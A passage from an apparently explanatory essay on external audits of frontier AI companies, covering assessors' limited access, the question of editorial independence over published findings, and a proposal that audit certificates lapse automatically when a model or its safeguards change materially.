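| Response to incidents | Nobody revises an assessment after an incident contradicts it | The incident involved a different model or setting |

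Some of these signs are already partly visible. Axios reports that outside assessors get short testing periods and limited access because companies admit them voluntarily. Control over publication is still unsettled. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a Financial Express column, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has argued that assessors should publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. It suggests recording every redaction and every serious disagreement between a company and its assessor, so that outsiders would at least know when a report had left something out.

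Certificates that can lapse would allow a stronger test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they lapse automatically when a model or its safeguards change materially. If customers restricted their agents whenever a certificate lapsed and relaxed the restrictions when the developer renewed it, certificates would clearly be affecting exposure, and the incident rate in the certified periods would help to show whether the extra freedom was safe. If customers changed nothing, the certificate might still be wrong, but it would not be the reason they were taking the risk.
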